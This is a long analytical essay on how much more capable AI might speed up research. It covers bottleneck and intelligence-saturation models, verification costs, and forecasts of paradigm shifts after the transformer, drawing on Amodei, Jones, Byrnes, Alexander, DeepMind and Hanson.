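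Some of the hardest parts of research seem to be lagging. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from comparing well-specified tests with requests that busy researchers typed in a hurry. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as the length of project that a laboratory can hand over to a model.

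### What would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that u could be estimated indirectly from spending. Older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that one point on the capabilities index is equivalent to 15 to 30 percent more AI workers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running agents gives the effect on total research effort. If the share is 10 percent, one point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 percent. To reach the threshold of 15 percent, running agents would have to take up at least half of research spending.

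No laboratory publishes that share, but it must be rising quickly. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 its median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. But higher spending might not produce much more research. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed.

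Most of the other missing numbers already exist inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish:

- the computation used to train each model since 2024, and efficiency gains at several model sizes, to settle how fast efficiency grows
- yearly research spending, divided between staff, experiments, agents and data, to measure research effort
- the share of technical advances that AI produced, and how well agents, people and mixed teams do on real training problems for the same money.

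Even all of this would not isolate the effect of a better model on research, so Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so a laboratory could give the newer model to some research teams and the older one to the rest, with the same staff, chips and budget for agents. To meet the threshold, the teams with the newer model would have to make 15 percent more research progress. Results vary so much between teams that a 15 percent difference would be hard to detect. A trial of models six points apart would make detection easier, because the threshold would be a more than twofold difference. Repeating the trial with each new generation would show whether u is rising, and how fast.

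## What greater intelligence is worth

A trial like the one Cunningham and colleagues want would measure how much a slightly more intelligent AI helps research. The models described so far can't predict the result, because most of them represent AI only as a number of workers.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed studying the "marginal returns to intelligence". These are the extra results that come from making whoever does a task slightly more intelligent while everything else stays the same. Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are of little use once the planes run out. If intelligence becomes plentiful, progress will depend on whatever is still scarce. Amodei lists five candidates:

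- the speed of the outside world, since cells grow and people answer messages at their own pace
- data, which particle physicists lack when they try to choose between their many theories
- complexity, because in a chaotic system tiny errors grow so fast that far more computing power barely extends a forecast
- people, including their laws, their habits and the ethical limits on experiments
- the laws of physics.

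Amodei imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and runs as millions of copies, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that such AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but not 100 years of progress in one year. He also expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will matter less for other sciences than people imagine, because by then something other than intelligence will limit their progress.

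### Benjamin Jones's model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper on AI and growth, turns Amodei's question into equations. The laboratory in the model has a fixed budget and many necessary tasks, some done by people and some by machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The research speedup from better AI depends on three numbers: the share of tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, measures the bottlenecks, which are stronger when σ is lower.

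If machines become 1 percent better, progress speeds up by s percent, where s is the machines' share of research spending. This is because a laboratory can now get the same machine work for about 1 percent less money. If machines take a third of the budget, this frees a third of 1 percent of it, enough to buy a third of 1 percent more of every research input. In rich countries, wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and the rest also covers buildings and materials, so the machines' share is less than a third.

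The machines' share falls as they improve. When machine work becomes half as expensive, the laboratory doesn't want twice as much of it, because the extra work would be of little use without more human work to go with it. It therefore moves some of the savings to people. If machines become m times as good, the total gain is

speed-up = (1 − s × (1 − m^−(1−σ)))^(−1/(1−σ))

The table uses this formula with s at one third and σ at 0.5.

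| Improvement in machines | Speed of research | Machines' share of spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 33% |
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 26% |
| 10-fold | 1.7 | 14% |
| 100-fold | 2.0 | 5% |
| 1,000-fold | 2.2 | 2% |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 0% |

Once the machines are a hundred times better, improving them by another 1 percent speeds up research by only 0.05 percent. Research can't exceed 2.25 times its original speed because there are tasks the machines can't do, as in Tadepalli's model. If AI does only half of the machines' tasks and ordinary equipment does the rest, even infinitely good AI speeds up research by just 44 percent.

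Taking over new tasks speeds up research much more. Suppose machines start with half of all tasks and become infinitely good at everything they do. If they also take over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research becomes 4 times as fast. If they take over half, it becomes 9 times as fast, and if they take over 90 percent, 225 times. A tenfold acceleration, Benjamin Jones's standard for calling AI transformative, therefore requires machines to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however good they are. Beyond that point, the improvement they need falls quickly. If they take over 60 percent of the human tasks, they must become about 100 times as good, but at 80 percent, 10 times is enough.

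Jones concludes that if computers could do less than half of what human researchers do, Amodei's country of geniuses would not make research ten times as fast. Superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but the gain might be modest in drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much of the work. Jones points to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a Nobel prize. It was a radical improvement at an important task, but did not by itself make drug design much faster.

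A σ of 0.5 is typical of the estimates Jones and a coauthor made for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They based those estimates on the mix of people in research teams, and Jones assumes that machines and people depend on each other in the same way.

A deeper limitation is that greater intelligence in the model is equivalent to more workers. A machine that is twice as good at a task does exactly the work of two ordinary machines. Greater intelligence could also let machines take over tasks that used to need people, but Jones sets the share of automated tasks separately from how intelligent the machines are.

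### Intelligence and physical work

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into intelligence, which a worker could supply remotely by computer, and physical work, which requires a body or someone's presence. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though both take a lot of thought.

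If P is physical work and I is intelligence, output is

Y = (τ × P^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−τ) × I^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where τ (tau) is the weight of physical work and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between the two. Kording and Marinescu set τ to 0.2 and σ to 0.6. Suppose P and I both start at 1 and only intelligence grows. Ten times as much intelligence raises output 4.4-fold, and a hundred times as much raises it 8.7-fold. Because σ is below one, no amount can raise it more than about 11-fold. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation.

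The ceiling on output from greater intelligence is very uncertain because it depends on the elasticity of substitution between intelligence and physical work, which nobody has measured. At an elasticity of 0.9, output could rise about two million-fold, and above one there is no ceiling. Kording and Marinescu use the elasticity between capital and labour in American manufacturing, on the grounds that capital resembles physical work and labour resembles intelligence. They chose the weight of 0.2 for illustration.

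They also offer evidence that extra intelligence already brings diminishing returns. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140 and found that many had fairly ordinary success. He had rejected two future Nobel prize winners because they scored too low on his tests. Among the top 3 percent of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises. Information technology added at most one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, when computing power was growing exponentially.

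None of this is strong evidence about superintelligence. Success and pay depend on luck, health and choice of career as well as ability, and the studies cover only the range of human intelligence. The computers of the 1990s could calculate and store information but couldn't design an experiment. Kording and Marinescu also cite the falling productivity of research, but that evidence is about adding researchers, not making them more intelligent.

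A new idea can greatly change results even when physical inputs are fixed. Oral rehydration therapy, Romer's example of an idea, is a recipe that has saved many lives, although Kording and Marinescu remark that nobody knows a recipe that makes food vastly more enjoyable. People may be able to do far more with existing materials than they do now.

Physical work could also grow if AI made robots better and cheaper. Kording and Marinescu expect this to be slow, because the price of the average industrial robot fell by only about 80% between 1995 and 2025, while the price of a given AI task halves roughly every six months. If robots did spread, the same equation would apply, but fewer tasks would be reserved for people, which would raise the ceiling.

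### Checking what AI produces

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the scarce factor will be people's time for checking the work of AI. They write the cost of checking a task as

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay / expert's experience

The feedback delay is how long it takes to find out whether a result is good. A programmer learns within moments whether code runs, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet, while remaining responsible for the decision. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But if an expert with twice the experience charges three times as much, checking costs 50 percent more.

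More computing power and knowledge steadily reduce the cost of getting AI to do a task, but not the time people need to verify the work. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect a growing number of tasks that AI can do cheaply but nobody can afford to verify. In their model, only verified work is productive. If people can verify a fifth of what a million AI agents do, the agents contribute as much as 200,000 reliable ones, and the rest of their work wastes resources or causes hidden damage. Using a second AI to verify the first one's work may not help, because the two can share blind spots.

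Catalini and colleagues' production equation doesn't cap the value AI can create, although they describe human verification as a strict cap on it. The equation combines verified work with human judgement at an elasticity of substitution of one, so effective labour can grow without limit as verified work increases. With equal weights, a hundred times as much verified work raises effective labour tenfold. There would be a cap only if the share of work that people can verify kept shrinking as the number of agents grew.

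Some fields need no experiments, and their results are much easier to check than to find. The economist Noah Smith notes on the blog Noahpinion that in 2026 AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in algebra. It found a counterexample, which mathematicians could quickly check by calculation. A great increase in intelligence can be useful immediately in such fields, because progress doesn't have to wait for experiments or lengthy verification.

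### Chollet's upper bound

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence itself has an upper limit, apart from the limits set by what it has to work with. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that the field needed a definition of intelligence that would allow comparisons between machines and people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, a page on the test he designed for this purpose, defines intelligence as how efficiently someone or something learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks. Efficiency can have a maximum, so intelligence defined this way can too. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Further improvements hardly matter once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere.

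A guessing game shows how such a limit works. Someone picks a number between one and a million, and a player has to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Trying one number after another takes about half a million questions on average, while halving the remaining numbers each time takes about 20. A superintelligence could not reliably do better, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only about a million possibilities.

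Chollet admits that even clever people fall short of the limit, and that machines have faster processing and better memories. But he thinks people can get much of the same benefit from computers and other tools. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, similarly think there are few real-world tasks at which AI can outperform people by as much as it does at chess. For example, they think trained people are already close to the limit that chance imposes on predicting elections.

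A limit on intelligence would make superintelligence less valuable only if people were already close to that limit, and nobody has measured how close they are. Even if they are close, a small improvement could matter a great deal in long projects. If a project has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, a researcher who gets each step right 99 percent of the time succeeds in 37 percent of projects. One who gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time succeeds in 90 percent.

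Smith adds that some patterns in nature may be too complicated for any person to grasp, much as nobody had reduced human language to simple rules before AI learned to use it. People can't solve this by working in teams, because each has to put what they know into words the others can understand. An AI that holds all the data at once could use these patterns even if it reasoned no better than a person.

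### What numbers cannot replace

A superintelligent researcher might have ideas that no number of ordinary researchers would ever have. If so, counting workers could badly underestimate how much AI research would speed up.

A modeller can account for researchers' quality by converting it into an equivalent number of researchers, one step at a time. Suppose slightly better researchers make progress 1.5 times as fast, and that tripling the number of researchers would have the same effect. If six such steps separate an average researcher from a genius, a team of geniuses works about 11 times as fast, and each genius counts as 729 average researchers. The calculation gives the right speed if every step brings the same gain, even though 729 average people might never match one genius. But that gain comes from comparing people with each other, and the steps that matter most for superintelligence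 lie above the human range.

The gains could be larger there. Human researchers have already found most of the ideas that are easy for people to find. An AI that understood and remembered the whole scientific literature could combine facts that no single person has known together, and might easily make many discoveries that are almost impossible for people. In Cunningham and Shetty's analogy, it would be the first picker tall enough to reach a part of the tree still full of apples. Each more intelligent generation of AI could have the same advantage over the one before.

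More copies of an AI would not necessarily help. In an example from *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Output depends on both skills, and the weaker one counts for more, so either kind of worker alone has a competence of 1.8. A balanced team of coders and writers averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 3 at both beats every person working alone, but a team of its copies still has a competence of 3, so the balanced team outperforms any number of copies. An AI that scored 6 at both would outperform the balanced team.

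Larger teams can still produce more per worker by dividing up the work, until coordination becomes too difficult. Imas and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding AI agents reduced performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning tasks whose steps had to be done in order. But copies of one model share information more easily than people do, as Trammell also argues, and need not have competing careers. If they learned to coordinate well enough, every additional copy would make the others more productive, and a large group could do far more than its members could working separately.

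Amodei argues from the history of biology that talent matters more than the number of researchers. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in the field. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, and many came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Amodei thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The history is consistent with talent mattering more than numbers but doesn't prove it, because scientists with one famous discovery also get more money and better students for the next, and a larger number of ordinary biologists might also have seen the use of CRISPR sooner.

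Amodei's most important disagreement with Benjamin Jones is about whether bottlenecks last. Amodei expects them to limit what intelligence can do at first, but thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of them. It might, for example, replace an experiment on animals with one on cells, or design a better instrument for collecting data. In Jones's model, this would mean that greater intelligence raises the share of research that machines can do. If machines took over 90 percent of human tasks instead of 25 percent, the limit would rise from 4 to 225 times today's speed.

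### A drug that takes years to test

Suppose researchers need four years to find a new cancer drug and six to test it on patients. If AI finds the drug instantly, the total falls from ten years to six, so development is only 1.7 times as fast. A more intelligent AI wouldn't reduce the total further if it only sped up the search. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, the long wait for results also makes the drug expensive to verify, no matter how well the AI understands it.

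Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large trial can distinguish a benefit that small from chance. If half of patients die within a year and a drug lowers this to 45 percent, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. If a better drug lowers it to 25 percent, about 55 patients in each group are enough, so the same number of volunteers could test 28 times as many drugs. Greater intelligence would therefore make trials smaller by producing better drugs, even if hospitals ran the trials exactly as they do now.

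Both trials still have to follow patients for a year. The smaller one would probably miss a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand, because there is only about a 5 percent chance that any of the 55 people who take the drug would have it. Regulators might accept that risk in a drug for a deadly cancer, but not in one that millions of healthy people would take.

Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. His essay assumes that each effective drug would take about a year, with many trials running at once. If a cure takes four rounds of trials, each building on the last, it would arrive in four years instead of 24. That pace fits Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. It also explains why he doubts that AI could make that much progress in one year.

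To test drugs faster, researchers would need an early sign that a drug works, such as a chemical in the blood that predicts survival. A superintelligent AI might discover one that people have missed. But a drug can change the chemical without helping the patient, so researchers would first have to confirm that the sign still predicts survival in people who take the drug. Confirming this could take decades for a treatment against ageing.

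## How a change of paradigm enters the models

Amodei's estimate that about one discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology fits badly with Jones's equation, in which every bit of research adds a little to the level of technology. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn offered a possible reason for such uneven progress in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that researchers in a field usually share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions from which they learn what to work on and what a good answer looks like. Most do what Kuhn called normal science, which extends the paradigm without questioning it. Occasionally, problems the paradigm can't handle accumulate and the field moves to a different one. Astronomers before Copernicus kept improving an Earth-centred model of the heavens by adding circles to the planets' paths, but they could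 never have reached a Sun-centred model by adding more.

The current paradigm in AI is, roughly, the large language model based on the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. Jones's equation can't represent a switch to another paradigm. It has a single scale for technology, A, and a single number, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, so a nearly exhausted approach and a new one are points on the same curve. Modellers can deal with this in at least four ways, which lead to very different forecasts.

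### Averaging breakthroughs into a trend

Most of the forecasts so far average breakthroughs into a steady trend. This works well over a long period, but if breakthroughs are rare and large, it is usually far off over a few years. Suppose ordinary research doubles algorithmic efficiency every year, and about once in nine years a breakthrough multiplies it by 30. Over a century, efficiency grows by an average of almost threefold a year. Projecting that trend over the next three years gives a 25-fold gain. But if breakthroughs come at random, there is a 72 percent chance that none arrives in that time and the gain is only eightfold. A single breakthrough would make it 240-fold.

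Apparently steady progress can also be the delayed effect of one breakthrough. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) imagines that developers switch from an older design to the transformer in 2018 and then never improve their algorithms again. Suppose the transformer's advantage is ten times as large for the big models of 2025 as for the small ones of 2018. A common way of measuring progress would still show efficiency rising by about 39 percent a year over that period.

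Something like this may have happened. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain in training efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Their group, MIT FutureTech, attributes most of the gain to innovations that help more in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this only weak evidence against projecting past progress forward, and says it could be evidence for or against a software intelligence explosion.

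### Successive S-curves

A second approach gives each paradigm a ceiling. Ord uses the logistic equation as an example of growth that starts out exponential and then levels off:

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. At half the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen by half. If efficiency at first triples each year, a paradigm that starts at 1 percent of its ceiling improves 50-fold in the first 4.2 years and slightly less than twofold in the next 4.2.

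Each new paradigm has a higher ceiling. Suppose the field is at 1 percent of the new ceiling whenever a paradigm arrives. Efficiency then grows about 2.5-fold a year on average if each paradigm arrives when its predecessor has reached half its ceiling, and about 1.7-fold if it arrives at 99 percent. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), the futurist Ray Kurzweil similarly pictured technology as a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last, that together would add up to exponential growth.

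*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that the number of ideas computer science researchers are actively working on has followed S-curves over 36 years. The ceiling on that number rose after AlexNet (an image recognition network from 2012), again after the transformer, and again after large language models. But the number later fell below the ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. It already seems to be bending downwards for language models, although there are too few years of data to be sure. The cycles appear to be getting shorter. However, a count of active ideas doesn't measure how good AI is, and the count may fall because researchers drop rival ideas when one of them works.

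If a model puts a ceiling on the current paradigm, a larger AI workforce reaches that ceiling sooner but can't go beyond it. A software intelligence explosion would then stall until someone found the next paradigm. Slowing growth would give some warning of the stall, but wouldn't indicate when it would end. The equation doesn't determine that date, so the modeller has to choose it.

### Breakthroughs that arrive at random

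In a model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt presented in 1992, the date depends on research. According to Scientific American, companies in the model spend money on research to improve their chances of finding a new product, which then displaces the old one. Aghion and Howitt call this creative destruction. They shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Joel Mokyr (NBER, *Philippe Aghion, Peter Howitt, and Joel Mokyr Awarded 2025 Nobel Prize*).

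Research can't bring a breakthrough on a chosen date, but more researchers make one likelier in any given year. With an allowance for duplicated effort, the model becomes

breakthroughs per year = φ × L^λ

where φ (phi) is the productivity of research and L is research effort. The average wait is one divided by this rate, and the chance of at least one breakthrough within t years is 1 − e^(−t / average wait).

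Suppose a breakthrough comes every nine years on average and λ is 0.5. If research effort rises tenfold, the rate of breakthroughs rises by a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.16, and the average wait falls to about 2.8 years.

| Research effort | Average wait | Chance within 3 years | One wait in ten is longer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 9 years | 28% | 21 years |
| 10 times | 2.8 years | 65% | 6.6 years |
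| 100 times | 0.9 years | 96% | 2.1 years |

If research effort stays constant, a breakthrough is no more likely in the tenth year of waiting than in the second. Past trends therefore don't help predict when it will happen, though the amount of research gives a rough idea of how likely it is.

Breakthroughs may also get harder to find. If each one halves the productivity of the search for the next, research effort has to quadruple each time to keep the average wait the same. In a research feedback loop, the waits then get shorter only if each breakthrough more than quadruples the AI workforce. This is the random version of the condition that λ/β must exceed one.

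The calculation also assumes that the extra researchers look for new paradigms. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will mostly speed up normal science and produce many incremental results, while paradigm shifts become rarer. A laboratory could then have a hundred times as much research labour and still wait nine years for a new paradigm.

### A new paradigm that starts the count again

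None of these calculations shows how fast progress would be after the change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes fast progress, which can follow a single steep curve, from discontinuous progress, in which AI's ability or its rate of improvement jumps. A new paradigm could cause both kinds of jump by resetting efficiency and the difficulty of further progress.

To include the reset, let a be the progress made since the current paradigm began. The growth rate of efficiency is then δ × L^λ / a^β, and a returns to 1 when a new paradigm arrives.

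In the earlier case where AI does all the research, λ is 1 and β is 1.5, progress slows. The first four doublings of efficiency took 87 months, and the fifth would take another 48. If a new paradigm arrives after the fourth doubling, it starts at the old one's level of efficiency, but its easy discoveries have yet to be made. The laboratory now has 16 times its original AI workforce, so the next doubling takes 23 days. Four doublings take less than six months and ten take under five years. The same ten would have taken about 300 years under the old paradigm. The returns to research are below one throughout, so an estimate of λ/β would correctly have ruled out self-sustaining acceleration but would not have predicted the burst.

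The result is very different if the new paradigm starts far behind. Suppose its first systems are only a sixteenth as efficient as the best old ones. The laboratory sets its existing AI workforce to improving them, and they match the old ones after about three years. The laboratory is then back where it was, with the next doubling 48 months away. Switching is worthwhile only if the new paradigm improves faster than the old one did, or can go further. Until the new systems catch up, they also don't appear on a chart of the best available AI.

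### How soon the next one might come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in Astral Codex Ten in May 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander disputes some people's conclusion that superintelligence must be far away if it needs a new paradigm. He first considers how much would have to change, and argues that human-level AI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, still expects it to use deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. On that view, researchers would only have to return to the point where the field adopted the transformer and develop an alternative.

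To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If t years have passed since the last breakthrough of a given size, then

chance of another within x years = x / (t + x)

The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of another advance as large reaches 25 percent after three more years and 50 percent after nine. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 percent after about five years. People who expect language models to be enough for human-level AI think it will arrive at roughly that time.

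The table applies the formula to other events on Alexander's list of landmarks.

| Last comparable event | Years since | 25% chance within | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 5% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 25% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 43% |
| Long reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 60% |

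The exact dates matter little. Dating the start of deep learning to AlexNet in 2012 instead of to 2010 changes the estimate from 5.3 years to 4.7. But the three-year chance ranges from 5 to 60 percent depending on the size of the advance needed for superintelligence, and the formula can't determine how large that advance must be.

The random-arrival model gives Lindy's Law if nobody knows the rate of breakthroughs and every rate seems equally likely beforehand. Over three years, the chance of a replacement is 25 percent under Lindy's Law and 28 percent with a known average wait of nine years. Over 27 years, the chances are 75 and 95 percent. If nothing has replaced the transformer by 2035, Lindy's Law will give a 25 percent chance over the next six years instead of three, while the forecast with a known average will stay the same.

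The formula also uses the number of years passed instead of the amount of research done. If the number of researchers has grown by 20 percent a year since 2017, and a breakthrough takes a certain amount of research regardless of how long that research lasts, the chance of a breakthrough reaches 25 percent after 1.3 years. Alexander thinks that more researchers usually make up for ideas getting harder to find, and that the number of AI researchers is growing unusually fast, so the wait should be shorter than Lindy's Law predicts. But the next large advance might not be the one that superintelligence needs. In the random-arrival model with a nine-year average, if only one in three large advances would lead to superintelligence, the chance of such an advance within three years falls from 28 to 11 percent.

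Alexander doesn't expect a long delay between discovery and use. Companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and a new method could use existing data centres. Alexander also argues that laboratories have little reason to risk pursuing a new paradigm while language models keep improving with scale. If the models stop improving, Alexander expects laboratories to try the alternatives they already have, and progress to continue from where it left off after a few months of confusion. Existing trends would then remain a good guide through a change of paradigm. This is the most speculative part of the argument, because it requires a suitable alternative to be nearly ready when the old approach fails.

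### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Byrnes expects a much sharper break. He thinks the human cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which starts out almost random and has to learn nearly everything. About 25,000 genes have to specify the whole body, including the brain, so the algorithm can't be extremely complicated. This algorithm enabled people to invent science and build companies without anyone to copy. Byrnes doubts that language models will ever manage such projects unaided, because most of their ability comes from imitating human text.

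In 2025 Byrnes guessed that someone would find an algorithm of this kind in 5 to 25 years. He thought one gaming graphics card might be enough to train it to human level. He also thought that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take at most 30 person-years of further research and two calendar years, and might even happen within a single training run.

The interval is so short because a system that learns from scratch, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, impresses people only after most of the hard work is done, whereas one that learns by imitation becomes useful long before it matches people. The system that learns from scratch can then continue past human level with little further research. In this scenario, AI can become superintelligent quickly even if the research feedback loop is weak. Trends in language models would give no warning, because the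 new paradigm would look like an obscure academic speciality until shortly before it produced superintelligence.

If researchers get close to the best version of an algorithm soon after discovering it, a new paradigm wouldn't need decades of refinement. Byrnes finds some evidence for such quick progress in the history of language models, though he calls it fairly weak. He estimates that, leaving aside the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training only about ten times as efficient since 2018. A recent small model called nanochat, trained for $73, matches GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 for about $43,000. Byrnes's rough guess is that learning algorithms account for a factor of about five in that 600-fold saving, and that cheaper hardware, better data and tuning for particular chips account for the rest.

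The cortex shows that a suitable algorithm exists, but not that researchers will find it soon or that it will run on a gaming graphics card. It has also become less clear that superintelligence needs such an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists AI achievements by 2026, including a solution to a famous problem about fluid flow and the rewriting of a 500,000-line program in under two weeks. Neither meets Byrnes's test of founding and running a large company, but the first is hard to explain as imitation.

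### DeepMind's case for continuity

Google DeepMind, by contrast, bases its safety plans on the expectation that the current paradigm will continue. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) argue that it will probably remain dominant until at least 2030. More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, and they see no clear obstacle to further gains in all three. They cite an analysis that found a training run 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would be technically feasible by 2030.

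Any rival paradigm would also start at a disadvantage. Companies have bought chips and trained staff for the current approach, and while it keeps working they have little reason to risk money on another. Shah and colleagues know of no alternative that comes close to it. They concede that rising costs strengthen the incentive to find a cheaper paradigm, and that there have been many paradigm shifts in the past.

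The argument about incentives is strongest for the leading laboratories. In Aghion and Howitt's model, the current leader does no research because a breakthrough would destroy its own profits, so outsiders make the discovery that replaces it. If the next paradigm needs little computing power, as Byrnes expects, the leaders' investments in computing power would do little to protect them. The lack of a visible rival is also weak evidence that they are safe, if rivals look unimpressive until late.

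Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a paradigm. Shah and colleagues define the current one as scaling up computation and data, using them for learning and search, and finding algorithms that do this more efficiently. A successor to the transformer would belong to the same paradigm. Even Byrnes's algorithm would fit most of the definition, since it learns. Shah and colleagues' examples of true alternatives are systems that hardly learn at all and computer emulations of human brains. A broader definition makes the paradigm more likely to persist, but its persistence then rules out fewer developments.

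Shah and colleagues also expect AI's general abilities to improve fairly smoothly as computation, data and research effort increase, but not necessarily as time passes. If AI multiplied research effort tenfold within a month, ability could jump suddenly in that month even though it rose smoothly relative to research effort. Developers who measured research effort would have warning, but perhaps very little time to act on it. One study that Shah and colleagues cite predicted overall benchmark scores after a tenfold increase in computation with errors of up to 20 percentage points, so a sizeable surprise would still be possible. They accept that a large enough paradigm shift could bring new problems and a different rate of progress, and that they would then have to rethink their approach.

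Genewein and colleagues, who include three of the same DeepMind researchers, are more open to a change of paradigm. They treat paradigm shifts as one of four routes to superintelligence and think the current paradigm might equally well reach its limits by the end of the decade.

### Hanson on small steps

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any single discovery will matter so much. He argued on his blog Overcoming Bias in 2018 that research on innovation in general finds most of the value in many small improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go better than any human without studying human games, as evidence that AI is different. Hanson replied that one large advance is weak evidence of how common large advances are, just as one big earthquake is weak evidence of how common big earthquakes are, and that two large advances in a row would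 have been stronger evidence.

Hanson also proposed using citations to test whether machine learning depends unusually heavily on a few breakthroughs. In most disciplines, a similar share of papers receives many times the field's average number of citations. If machine learning relied more on breakthroughs, its citations should be unusually concentrated, but Hanson expected that they would not be. He recognised that the test could be flawed, because citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field instead of how much it achieves. The most important paper in a field of tiny advances could then be as famous as the transformer paper.

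In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson applies the same reasoning to the brain. He thinks language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture. This conflicts with Byrnes's hope of finding one fairly simple algorithm behind human intelligence. Bergal (2019) reported that Hanson then thought human-level AI was a century or more away. That now looks much too long, but progress in small steps can also be fast.

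If Hanson is right, averaging is a sound way to treat breakthroughs, trends give good warning, and one laboratory is unlikely to leap far ahead. A reader of the blog objected that many small steps can still produce a sudden result. None of the improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb caused a nuclear explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from nothing to about 20 kilotons.

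Forecasters can prepare for a change of paradigm without settling the argument. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring that can detect sudden breaks in a trend as well as extrapolate it. One sign is a method that does badly in small experiments but improves unusually fast with scale. Suppose a rival to the transformer needs eight times as much computation for the same result, and this disadvantage halves whenever the experiments become ten times larger. The rival would match the transformer after a thousandfold increase, and researchers could predict this from a few small, inexpensive experiments. They would get much less warning of a method that needed hardly any computation.

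## Where breakthroughs came from and whether AI can make the next

The switch to the transformer is recent enough for researchers to rerun it and measure its benefit. Gundlach and colleagues took small language models and replaced one component at a time, such as the method for adjusting the network during training, with an older version. They then measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the newer components saved less than half the computation, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the design that came before the transformer, but all of them together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

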